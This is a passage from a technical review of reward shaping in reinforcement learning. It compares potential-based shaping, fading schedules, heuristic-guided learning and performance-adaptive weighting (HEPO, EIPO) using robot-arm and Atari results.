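The first bracket is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The last term adds a small reward at every step for being in a state of high progress. With γ at 0.99, an arm waiting at 90% progress receives 0.009 per step. According to *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a policy trained on the plain increase in progress learns to stay in a safe, unfinished state rather than risk an attempt at completion. The paper's method uses the potential-based form instead.

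### AtomicRL: a linear fade on a pretrained policy

*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of fading on a robot arm. It starts from a vision-language-action policy, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Such a policy first learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning. The main test is LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks, each made up of several subtasks.

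The true reward arrives only at the end of an episode. If the arm completes three subtasks and drops the object in the fourth, the episode counts as a failure, and training discourages the correct early actions along with the bad late one. PPO judges an action by adding up the critic's errors (the bracket in the critic's training rule) from that step onwards, with later errors counting for less. AtomicRL's main change is to this sum. When a failed subtask follows a completed one, errors from the failed subtask get only 30% of their usual weight in the sums for the earlier actions.

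To find the boundaries between subtasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 150 annotated recordings to estimate progress and completion. The same network supplies the dense reward. For a task of K subtasks, the potential is

Φ = (number of subtasks completed + progress in the current one) / K

so an arm halfway through the second of four subtasks is at (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. The shaping reward is γΦ′ − Φ, and its weight at training iteration n is

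α(n) = α₀ [1 − (1 − ρ) x(n)]

Here x(n) rises linearly from 0 to 1 between a chosen start and end iteration, and ρ is the share of the weight that remains afterwards. This is an additive fade. Zhang and colleagues do not give the values of α₀, ρ or the two iterations, so it is unclear how long the fade lasted and whether the weight reached zero.

A fade can still help even though the reward has the potential-based form, because the software gives no shaping reward on the last step of an episode. Exact potential-based shaping would subtract the accumulated shaping reward on that step. Without this correction, an arm that gets three quarters of the way and then fails keeps nearly 0.75 times the shaping weight. This fits the reason Zhang and colleagues give for the fade, which is that a lasting extra reward may dilute the signal for success and favour local gains.

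They compared reward schemes from a deliberately weak starting policy, trained on fewer demonstrations than the one in their main experiments.

| Reward | Plain PPO | With the new way of assigning credit |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Success plus a reward per subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Success plus progress reward, constant weight | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Success plus progress reward, faded | not run | 89.6% |

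The faded reward has the highest score, but the margin over the constant one is 0.6 points. With ten tasks and 50 trials each, every figure rests on 500 test episodes, so 0.6 points is three episodes. The standard error of a success rate near 89% is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 500) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. For the difference between two such rates it is about 2 points, more than three times the observed gap. Each version would need more than 20,000 test episodes to put a gap of 0.6 points two standard errors from zero. This counts only chance in the test episodes, and repeating the training with other random seeds would add more variation.

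Zhang and colleagues tried a fade because subtask rewards beat the constant progress reward by 89.4% to 89.0%, a difference of two episodes. Even the faded reward's lead of 1.8 points over no shaping is slightly less than one standard error of the difference. The new way of assigning credit added 9.6 points, about four standard errors. The table has no result for a faded reward under plain PPO, which would have been its most useful entry. A fade had more to improve on there, because the constant progress reward added 3.6 points under plain PPO and only 1.2 under the new method.

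### What a pretrained policy changes

An untrained arm has almost no successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 128 episodes has about a 1.3% chance of containing a success. A policy that already succeeds half the time produces about 64 successes and 64 failures in the same size batch, which the learning method can compare directly.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments started with policies that no longer needed dense rewards to discover the task. One succeeded in 89.0% of LIBERO-Long episodes before any reinforcement learning. Plain PPO with only the sparse reward raised this to 95.4% in 200 updates, and the full AtomicRL method reached 99.0%. Dense rewards can still help such a policy work out which of its many actions caused a failure. The case for fading is different for these policies, because there is less to gain from the early dense phase and a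 misleading reward can damage a policy that is already good.

Several recent methods use no dense rewards. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) and *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) both improve pretrained policies with a reward of 0 or 1 per episode. The arm must still explore, so the latter rewords the instruction. An arm that fails when told to "open the drawer" may succeed when told to pull the handle towards itself, and the success earns the same reward.

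The better a pretrained policy already is at a task, the less it needs a shaped reward. *Self-Correcting VLA* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept a pretrained policy frozen and trained a small second network to correct its actions. The second network received a dense reward equal to the cosine of the angle between the arm's actual movement and the direction the pretrained policy had predicted. Removing this reward made almost no difference on placing a sphere, where the frozen policy already succeeded in all 50 test episodes. On inserting a peg, where the frozen policy succeeded half the time, the reward cut the average episode length from 800 steps to 650.

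Liu and colleagues also compared fading with keeping the reward, but they faded it within each episode, not over the course of training. The reward's weight falls as the arm gets closer to finishing, because the prediction is least reliable during fine contact. With a constant weight, performance on both tasks got worse late in training, and the arm took more steps or settled on a poor solution. The experiment shows that guidance can hurt near the end of a task, but it doesn't test whether to remove guidance late in training.

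Other results suggest that a pretrained policy can still gain from dense feedback. *WISE* (2026), a method for improving pretrained policies, averaged 68.3% success on three manipulation tasks with a reward for both progress and completion, against 57.3% with either one alone. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) presents a method that labels each stage of a simulated attempt by how far the arm has got. On a physical arm, the method succeeded one to five more times in 90 trials than PPO trained on success or failure alone, depending on the starting policy and the test conditions. The two methods also update the policy differently, so the comparison does not establish that the progress labels caused the improvement.

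Policies trained from scratch still depend on shaping. In *LaGEA*, Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2025) trained simulated arms this way on ten Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a puck. With fixed goals, average success was 37% with the sparse reward alone and 80% with an added dense reward from a vision-language model. On pushing, the figures were 0% and 100%. The weight of the dense reward fell as the success rate rose, though never to zero. On a few of the tasks, the researchers also removed components one at a time, including the adaptive weight, and the full method finished 19% ahead of the best reduced version.

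When a dense reward is used with pretrained policies, it is usually kept at a constant, modest weight. In simulation, Fang and colleagues scaled the progress reward so that it could add up to at most 1 over an episode, the same as the reward for success, so hovering just short of the goal could never earn more than finishing. On a physical arm, they subtracted 1 at every step and added the progress score, so the arm lost a little reward for each moment it waited. Compared with training on the sparse reward alone, the simulated runs did as well or better. Success on the physical arm rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket, which are gains of two and three successes in ten trials per policy. They did not try fading the reward, and with these weights the arm had no exploit that fading could remove.

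## The case for shaping that never has to be removed

Fang and colleagues ruled out an exploit by capping their progress reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping reward similarly protects against exploits in any task, even if the designer's hints are poor. On this view, a shaping reward that needs fading has the wrong form, and the designer should rebuild it rather than fade it out.

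### Rewarding changes in a score

The designer gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ(s). For a robot arm, the potential might rise as the gripper gets closer to the object. The shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Roughly speaking, the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher score and pays the gain back when it leaves.

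The guarantee comes from adding up these rewards over an episode. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except the two ends, which for an episode of T steps leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential Φ of every final state to zero, the discounted shaping rewards in an episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot choose s₀, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best. The total is also −Φ(s₀) in a task that never ends, provided the potentials are bounded, because the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero.

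Forbes and colleagues trace the rule that final states have zero potential to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Without this rule, an agent gains extra shaped reward by ending the episode in a state with a high potential, as AtomicRL's arm could.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to be safe if the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this does not rule out every other form, because some are safe when the designer knows more about the task.

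This example, with invented numbers, shows the cancellation. An agent near a goal can walk round a loop of four positions, A, B, C and D, with potentials of 2, 3, 4 and 3. From C it can also step to the goal, which has a potential of zero. That step ends the episode and gives a true reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The table compares the potential-based reward with one that gives 1 for every step closer to the goal and nothing for a step away. Randløv and Alstrøm's first bicycle reward had the same flaw of giving nothing for a step away.

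| | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Step from B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 |
| Step from C to D | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3 |
| Step from D to A | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Step from C to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Total from A: circling for ever | 5.52 | −2.00 |
| Total from A: going to the goal, with the true reward | 3.52 | −1.19 |

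With the progress reward, circling earns more than reaching the goal. With the potential-based reward, some steps of the loop still earn positive reward, but a full lap loses more than it gains. The shaping adds −2, the negative of A's potential, to the totals for both circling and reaching the goal. The totals therefore differ only by the true reward, which is 0.81 after discounting over two steps.

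### What a fade does to such a reward

AtomicRL faded a reward of this kind. If its weight β stays fixed during an episode, the shaping rewards sum to −βΦ(s₀), which is still the same for every policy. A designer can therefore lower β between episodes and keep the guarantee within each one.

The weight can also change in the middle of an episode. Software that trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel often updates the policy after a few dozen steps, so a long episode can span many updates, each with a new weight. Let β(t) be the weight at step t, and let the final state have a potential of zero. Collecting the terms in Φ(s_t) as before, the shaping total becomes

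−β(0) Φ(s₀) + Σ γ^t [β(t−1) − β(t)] Φ(s_t)

with the sum running over every step after the first. The sum is a remainder that no longer cancels. While the weight falls, the square bracket is positive, so the agent earns something simply for being in a state with a high potential. This is the kind of standing payment that the potential-based form was meant to abolish.

The remainder is tiny in a slow fade. If the potential is never above 1, γ is 0.99, and the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 10 million steps, each step adds at most one ten-millionth to the remainder, and the discounted total is at most about 0.00001. If the fade instead happens within one episode of 1,000 steps, the remainder can reach about 0.1, which is more than the discounted value of a true reward of 1 that is 250 steps away.

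Switching the shaping off abruptly in mid-episode puts the entire drop into one step. In the loop above, suppose the shaping ends just as the agent arrives at C. The agent has collected 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24 in shaping reward, and its total stays there instead of ending at −2.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed how to avoid the remainder. They let the potential itself depend on time and calculate each reward from the potentials in force when the agent visited the two states:

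F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The terms cancel as before and leave minus the potential of the first state at the start. To fade a reward correctly, the designer therefore has to put the weight inside the potential:

F = γβ(t+1) Φ(s′) − β(t) Φ(s)

In the loop, the step from B to C now earns 0.9 × 0 × 4 − 1 × 3 = −3, so the total is 0.7 − 0.9 × 3 = −2, which is correct. The change takes one line of code, but none of the schedule-based methods that Bahrpeyma classified uses it, because they multiply a fixed shaping term by a changing weight.

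Devlin and Kudenko argued in 2012 that an agent can converge even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had held, and demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing. Their proof also covers several agents learning together, as in the sumo contests. Shaping leaves the Nash equilibria (the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own) unchanged. It can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, so the guarantee is weaker in a contest than for a single agent.

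A replay buffer complicates the pairing of old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored step. If the software recalculates the potential of s′ but keeps the old value for s, the potentials no longer cancel. If it recalculates both from the current potential, each step has the ordinary potential-based form, but the agent faces a slightly different problem after every update. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the dynamic guarantee to keep improving a learned potential throughout training, and sets the potential of final states to zero.

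### Shaping as a set of starting values

For learners that store their estimates in a table, with one entry Q(s, a) for the value of each action a in each state s, potential-based shaping is also equivalent to a choice of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with every entry at zero. The other receives no shaping reward and starts with every entry for state s at Φ(s).

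Suppose that both take the same action in s, receive the true reward r and arrive in s′. The shaped learner's error is

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ·0 − 0

and the other learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The two learners have equal temporal-difference errors, so their Q-tables change by the same amount. Wiewiora proved by induction that this holds at every later step, so the tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, and most learners choose actions by comparing a state's entries, so the two behave identically.

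For a table-based learner, potential-based shaping amounts to a choice of starting values, which experience overwrites. With a step size of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old entry, so after 50 updates the starting value directly contributes only about 0.5%. Its indirect influence lasts somewhat longer, because updates also use the entries of neighbouring states, which have starting values of their own. But if the learner keeps trying every action and its step size shrinks in the right way, it converges on the best policy whatever the starting values were. The shaping can have a lasting effect only if the learner stops exploring too soon and settles on the route the hints first favoured.

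The equivalence also shows that fading can do harm here. While the shaping is in place, the correct estimate for a state is its true value minus Φ(s). If the designer then removes the shaping, every estimate is too low by Φ(s), and the error is largest in the states nearest the goal. The learner has to correct all of them, and may for a time avoid the states near the goal. A gradual fade only spreads out the correction, even in Devlin and Kudenko's form, because the correct estimates change along with the potential.

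Wiewiora concluded from the result that a designer who stores values in a table should simply set the starting values and leave the reward alone. The equivalence also means that a bad potential can slow learning as much as bad starting values can. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

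Wiewiora's proof does not cover neural networks. A network stores all its estimates in the same parameters, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and a designer cannot easily set its starting values. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence between shaping and starting values also fails when the potential changes during training, because the starting values are set before those changes happen.

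### Heuristic-guided learning: a fade with a theory

Potential-based shaping may preserve the best policy without making it much easier to find. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) explains why. If the potential equaled the true long-term value of every state, an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. But a learner that keeps its original discount factor still tries to work out the distant consequences of each action.

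Their method, HuRL, also shortens the agent's horizon. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the long-term value of each state, and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. The agent trains on a changed reward and a changed discount factor:

r_new = r + (1 − λ) γ h(s′)

γ_new = λγ

The heuristic substitutes for the distant rewards that the smaller discount factor downweights. During training λ rises to 1, which removes the heuristic and restores the original problem. The table applies the formulas to γ = 0.99, with the horizon calculated as 1/(1 − γ_new).

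| λ | Weight of the heuristic | Discount factor | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.891 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.941 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 100 |

The agent's horizon lengthens mostly at the end. When λ reaches 0.99, the heuristic has almost disappeared from the reward, but the agent still looks only half as far ahead as it eventually will.

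HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. Adding to r_new the potential-based reward for the shortened problem, γ_new h(s′) − h(s), gives r + γh(s′) − h(s), which is the ordinary potential-based reward with h as the potential. HuRL therefore has the same optimal policies as potential-based shaping combined with a shorter horizon, but it keeps the critic's estimates on the same scale as in the original problem.

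The theory divides the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. One, the regret, arises because the agent has not fully solved the changed problem. The other, the bias, arises because the changed problem is not the real one. A small λ makes the regret easier to reduce, since a short horizon takes less data to learn, but it allows more bias. At λ = 1 the bias is zero. If the heuristic is within ε of the true value in every state, it follows from Cheng and colleagues' definitions that the bias is at most

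2(1 − λ) γε / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this bound on the bias is about 20ε at λ = 0.9 and 2ε at λ = 0.99, which is tighter than the published bound. Adding a constant to the heuristic does not change the bias, so only the differences in its values between states matter. An overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate, because it can attract the agent to a state that is not worth visiting.

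A ten-state example in the paper shows the value of completing the fade. The agent can move left to a small reward, or right past a penalty to a larger total. One heuristic came from a policy that moves at random. That policy scored poorly, but its values rose and fell across the states in the same way as the true values, and the agent found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or below. Another heuristic came from a short-sighted policy. The agent failed with it at λ = 0.5, but is guaranteed to succeed as λ approaches 1.

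Cheng and colleagues then tested HuRL on simulated robots, with soft actor-critic as the learning method and 30 random seeds per result. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, soft actor-critic did poorly both alone and with potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. In four tasks with dense rewards, they trained the heuristic on data from earlier policies. HuRL again learned faster overall, but only slightly faster on one robot, and it may have ended with a worse final policy on another. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. They attribute this partly to scale. In the reaching task, the heuristic multiplied distance by 100, while the true reward was only −1 per step. HuRL also had an advantage because they had tuned its schedule for each task and heuristic.

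One result counts against fading itself. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ almost constant at about 0.95, and fixing λ above 0.98 lowered performance. Within that training budget, the agent did better if it never returned to the original problem. The theory allows for this, since a little bias can hurt performance less than the extra difficulty of a long horizon.

### What the guarantee leaves out

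The proof by Ng, Harada and Russell is about the best policy, which an agent with a neural network may never reach. How fast and how far such an agent learns depends on details that don't affect the proof. For example, adding a constant c to every potential changes each step's reward by −(1 − γ)c but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improved deep reinforcement learning.

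Suppose the potential is minus the distance from the goal. With γ at 0.99, an agent that stands still 5 metres away earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 at every step. If the designer adds 10 to every potential, the same agent loses 0.05 per step. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an untrained agent has less reason to stand still when the potential is higher.

The scale of the potential matters in the same way. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) note that a potential makes no difference if its scale is too small, and outweighs the true reward and distracts the learner if its scale is too large. Finding the right scale takes extra training runs, as does finding a good fading schedule. The researchers avoided those runs by training many policies at once on the same data, each with its own potential and scale, and letting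 them vote on every action. On two standard benchmark problems, the vote did at least as well as policies with tuned scales. Their learners used simple linear estimates, not deep networks.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to the choice of scale, which saves tuning. In other comparisons, invariant methods often did worse than the plain heuristic they started from.

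A more practical objection is that few designers use this form. The usual sums of dense terms for walking robots and robot arms do not have it, nor do the reward functions that language models write. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote shaping rewards for small grid worlds and revised them after short test runs. In a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with it. Wang and colleagues state that these rewards carry no guarantee. A one-time bonus for picking up the key cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step is worse, because it can make waiting worthwhile, as in the lifting example.

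### Converting rewards that have the wrong form

One approach is to automatically convert an existing reward into an invariant one, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé made the first general attempt in 2015, but it failed. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and others later proved that the converted reward could still change the best policy after the first action of an episode. Behboudian and others then fixed the faulty guarantee with PIES, an additive fade.

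Forbes and colleagues (2024) revisited the problem for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The original theorem does not cover these bonuses because they depend on what the agent has already seen. Agents can also exploit them. In one experiment, an agent with a bonus for unpredictable events got stuck watching a screen that flashed random images.

Their method, PBIM, pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes it all back with interest. If the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, and the episode has N steps, the last step's shaping reward is

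−(F₀ γ^(1−N) + F₁ γ^(2−N) + … + F_(N−2) γ^(−1))

This late deduction, discounted back to the start, exactly cancels all the bonuses the agent has collected. The best policy is therefore the same as without the bonuses, provided that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. Because the deduction comes so late, the agent is slow to learn that the bonuses add nothing overall, and it explores in the meantime. In tests on two small grid worlds, the conversion stopped agents from settling on a poor policy, and in some cases it also sped up training.

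Long episodes may be a problem for this method. With γ at 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a correction of about −23,000 on the last, and a critic would have trouble learning from such a large number. Forbes and colleagues offer a version that subtracts the average bonus from each step, so that the final correction averages zero. A more general method, GRM, lets the designer spread the corrections over the episode, as long as they cancel each bonus exactly once and never before the agent receives it.

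A 2025 successor, ADOPS, uses the critic's own estimates to correct the bonus at each step so that it never makes a worse action look better. Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where the earlier corrections did no better than an agent without shaping. The guarantee for ADOPS assumes that training ends with a stable policy, which is harder to check than whether a sum of bonuses cancels.

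### Preserving only the outcome

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) uses a weaker requirement, that the agent ends up in the same place as it would under the true reward, though it may take a different route.

They illustrate the benefit of the weaker requirement with a small example. An agent has to reach a flag and grab it, but in one practice episode it walks past the flag without grabbing it. With a potential of 0.5 at the flag and a discount factor of 0.7, potential-based shaping gives a reward of 0.35 for arriving and −0.5 for leaving a step later, which discounts to −0.35. These rewards cancel, so the critic learns nothing about which way to walk. If the agent instead gets a plain reward of 0.5 for being at the flag, the critic immediately learns that walking toward the flag is better.

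The plain reward is safe under a condition on the discount factor. Suppose the goal pays 1 at every step the agent spends there, and no other state pays more than Δ. Waiting outside for ever is worth at most Δ/(1 − γ). If the agent reaches the goal at step t₀ and earns nothing on the way, it collects at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is therefore better whenever

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀−1))

With Δ at 0.5 and the goal 100 steps away, γ must exceed 0.993, so the common choice of 0.99 would be too low in the worst case. This restriction on γ disappears if the shaping reward rises at every step. The argument also assumes that the agent keeps receiving reward after it reaches the goal. If the episode ends at the first success, as in the example where the arm is rewarded only once for lifting, waiting can again be the better policy.

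Schubert and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to push a box to a target, with a shaping reward based on a rough plan of the movement. Some agents trained this way succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, but none did with potential-based shaping or the sparse reward alone. The researchers never had to remove the shaping, because the task was only to get the box to the target. If the speed or the route also matters, the relaxed reward no longer guarantees the right policy, so a designer would again have a reason to fade it out.

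## The case for letting task performance set the weight

A fixed schedule is a guess, made before training starts, about when the agent will stop needing the shaping reward, and it can be badly wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of HuRL, a hopping robot did best when the heuristic kept almost the same weight throughout, although their theory gives a reason to remove it. Several groups instead set the weight according to the agent's results. Their methods measure the return on the true reward, lower the weight of the shaping reward when it hurts performance, and can raise the weight again if the agent gets stuck.

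### HEPO: two policies and a constraint

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) object to both fixed weights and potential-based shaping. A fixed weight takes many runs to tune. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but that does not help if the agent never gets near it. The designer wants a policy that does better at the task than one trained on the dense reward alone.

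Their method, HEPO, turns that wish into a constraint. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π earns on the true reward, and H(π) for its return on the dense reward, which Lee and colleagues call the heuristic. HEPO trains two policies at the same time. The heuristic policy, π_H, learns from the dense reward alone, as is common in robotics. The other policy, π, is the one the designer will keep, and its objective is

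maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

So π may collect as much dense reward as it likes, provided it does at least as well at the task as π_H. A standard way to handle a constraint is to put a price on breaking it. The price here is a number α, which starts at 0 and cannot go below 0, and the objective becomes

J(π) + H(π) + α [J(π) − J(π_H)]

Since π has no control over J(π_H), it is in effect maximising (1 + α)J + H. At each step it therefore receives the reward

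(1 + α) r + h

where r is the true reward and h the dense one. After each round of training the software adjusts the price, with a small step size η:

α ← α − η [J(π) − J(π_H)]

If π does worse at the task than π_H, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the true reward gets more weight. If π does better, α falls.

Dividing the reward by 1 + α, which does not change the best policy, gives r + h/(1 + α). This has the form of an additive fade with a shaping weight of 1/(1 + α). The weight is 1 when α is 0, one half when α is 1 and one tenth when α is 9. It can fall and rise again, but it never exceeds 1 or reaches zero.

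### How the two policies share data

Each policy collects half of the episodes, and both learn from all of them. PPO normally learns only from the current policy's actions, so HEPO has to correct for the episodes the other policy collected. It multiplies each action's contribution by the probability that the learning policy would take that action, divided by the probability that the collecting policy would. When π learns from π_H's episodes, an action that π would take 30% of the time and π_H 20% of the time counts 1.5 times. PPO limits how far this ratio can push an update, so the method works best while the two policies behave similarly.

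The software also has to estimate J(π) − J(π_H). It does this by scoring the episodes of π with the heuristic policy's critic for the true reward, V_H. The critic's errors, added up over an episode with discounting, are

[r₀ + γV_H(s₁) − V_H(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV_H(s₂) − V_H(s₁)] + …

The critic's values cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, leaving the episode's true return minus V_H(s₀), which on average equals J(π) − J(π_H). HEPO also makes the estimate in the other direction, using π's critic to score episodes from π_H, and combines the two. The raw estimates are so unstable that Lee and colleagues take the median of the last eight before adjusting α.

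Each policy has separate critics for the true and the dense reward. A single critic for the combined reward would be out of date after every change in the weight α, whatever method sets it. With separate critics, a change in α alters only how the software adds up their outputs.

### Tests on 29 simulated tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 9 tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and 20 two-handed manipulation tasks from the Bi-DexHands benchmark, with five random seeds each. All 29 tasks come with carefully engineered dense rewards. In the 24 manipulation tasks, the true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the other five, which involved walking or flying, the true reward measured progress or accuracy in following commands, so it was also dense.

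The main measure was the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of another on the same task, averaged over the tasks. HEPO beat training on the dense reward alone with a probability of 62%, and the confidence interval lay above 50%, so the gain was consistent but not overwhelming.

The simple sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the dense reward alone. The sum is the most useful control because it is the reward HEPO would give if α stayed at 0. Lee and colleagues chose the sum's weighting by searching on three tasks and then used it for all 29, so tuning it separately for each task might close some of the gap. On the three search tasks, the sum's performance was sensitive to the weighting and HEPO's was not.

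Potential-based shaping did no better than the true reward alone, and HuRL did better than the true reward but not better than the dense one. An earlier version of *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, attributes the failure of such methods to limited training data. The results may also reflect how Lee and colleagues set up the comparison. They used the dense reward itself as the potential and as HuRL's heuristic. Both methods work best when that function approximates the long-term value of a state, but a dense reward describes only the current step and often includes motor penalties that depend on the action. The result is therefore evidence against using an ordinary dense reward in this way, but much weaker evidence against a potential designed for the purpose. In a separate test on HuRL's own sparse reaching task, HEPO only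 matched HuRL, though HuRL had been tuned for that task.

### Rewards written by non-experts

A second experiment tested whether HEPO still performs well with worse dense rewards. Lee and colleagues recruited twelve graduate students with varying experience to write dense rewards for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Each student wrote a reward, trained a policy with it, and revised the reward after looking at videos and learning curves. Half of the students trained with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then trained every method on all twelve final rewards. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy, and 1 is the score of PPO with the benchmark's original, expert-made reward. The typical score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

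| Method | Typical score | Chance of beating the dense reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 0.44 | |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |

HEPO was clearly better on 9 of the 12 rewards. Some of the students' mistakes were ordinary. One student gave the penalty on large actions a weight of 1, where the original reward used 7.5. Two others got the sign of the distance term wrong, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

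The comparison has no baseline trained on the simple sum of the true and dense rewards. PPO on the dense reward alone never received the true reward for reaching the goal, so it learned only from the student's terms, including the mistaken ones. Some of the gain from 0.44 to 0.94 may come from adding the true reward, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the changing weight. The quality of the dense reward also still mattered a good deal. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's average score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score of PPO on the dense reward alone.

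### EIPO: a reference policy trained on the true reward

HEPO adapts an earlier method from the same laboratory, EIPO. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced EIPO to control exploration bonuses, which are essential in a few video games but a distraction in many others. Like HEPO, EIPO trains two policies and adjusts a multiplier α, but its reference policy learns from the true reward alone. The constraint is that the policy with the bonus must earn as much true reward as the best policy without it. If the reference policy is optimal, any policy that meets the constraint is also optimal for the true reward, a guarantee that HEPO gives up.

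EIPO collects data with one policy at a time, switching when the objective stops improving, and updates the weight only at the end of one of the two stages. Chen and colleagues found it hard to train a critic on a reward whose weights kept changing, so they used a critic for the unweighted sum of rewards as an approximation.

The EIPO experiments covered 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game and about 49 million frames in most games. PPO with a constant bonus beat PPO without one with a probability of 49%, so the bonus did not help on average. EIPO beat PPO without a bonus with a probability of 65%.

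Chen and colleagues also tested a bonus that decays on a fixed schedule, in one of the few direct comparisons between a fade and a weight that follows performance. The bonus's weight fell linearly to a minimum, modelled on the way an earlier Atari agent reduced its random actions. This fading bonus did better than the constant one, and EIPO beat the fading bonus with a probability of 59%. Part of the fading bonus's lead over the constant one may come from rescaling the game's score, which the fading version also did and which helped by itself.

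The average scores on individual games show how much the answer depends on the task. In this table, every method with a bonus uses the rescaled game score.

| Game | No bonus | Constant bonus | Fading bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Carnival | 5,019 | 4,513 | 4,791 | 5,534 |
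| Gopher | 5,544 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

The fading bonus had a higher average than EIPO on at least 18 of the 61 games. So a designer training for one game might do as well with a fade, but would not know that in advance.

In most games α rose during training, so the bonus lost influence over time, much as in a fade, but in some games α fell. In Carnival, the score jumped near the end of training while α was falling, so the bonus was gaining weight when a schedule would have removed it. This is the best evidence that a bonus's weight should sometimes rise again, but it is a correlation in one game, and Chen and colleagues did not rerun the game with the late rise in the bonus's weight blocked.

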